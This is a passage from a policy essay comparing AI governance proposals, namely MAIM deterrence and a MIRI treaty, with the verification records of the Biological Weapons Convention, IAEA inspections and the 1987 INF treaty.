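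To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would respond to specific actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. MAIM is meant for governments and would do little to stop terrorists, who don't need a giant data centre. To counter terrorists, they propose tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring AI companies to screen for misuse, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

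The main objection is that threats of sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort, but points out that their milder options may stop working. If developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only credible threat left. The two nuclear powers would then have to decide whether to bomb each other's companies.

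Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that clear warnings and remote data centres would lower the risk of miscalculation, and that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. They note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which shows that governments think about preventive attacks. But the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the example is weak evidence that such threats stop a determined rival.

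*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. A rival can spot a new data centre by satellite, but METR could only roughly estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might miss a real acceleration or attack a company that had only bought more chips to serve its customers.

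The MIRI treaty could have a similar result, since its members would start with diplomacy and sanctions but might then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. The treaty's advantage is that inspectors would first have a chance to check whether the suspicion was true.

### What the biological and nuclear treaties suggest

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and China, each have a veto.

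The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Countries negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' secrets.

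The ban on biological weapons made them disreputable, and it obliges members to outlaw them at home, which gives police a basis for acting against terrorists. But a government that wanted to cheat was able to do so for almost two decades. A promise by the US and China to keep AI under control would be easier to break, because they have not defined what would violate it.

Inspection is difficult in biology because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a dangerous laboratory may fit in a few rooms. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI. Software might spot suspicious purchases or publications, but inspectors would still have to visit the sites in person.

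Nuclear inspection is the more hopeful precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, much as enriching uranium takes a large plant, and advanced chips, like enrichment equipment, come from few suppliers.

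Checking an AI agreement differs from nuclear inspection in some important ways. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one. A finished model can also leave the country as a file. The computation needed for a given AI ability reportedly falls threefold a year, while the amount of nuclear material that concerns inspectors hardly changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that figure fell as fast, it would be about 100 grams after five years.

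Nuclear inspectors have also failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Inspection had given other governments a warning, but they still had to decide how to respond.

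The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would require inspections inside the two leading powers. A closer model is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles and inspected each other's compliance. Those inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed, but inspectors under a treaty on self-improvement would have to judge whether a data centre full of permitted chips was doing forbidden research.
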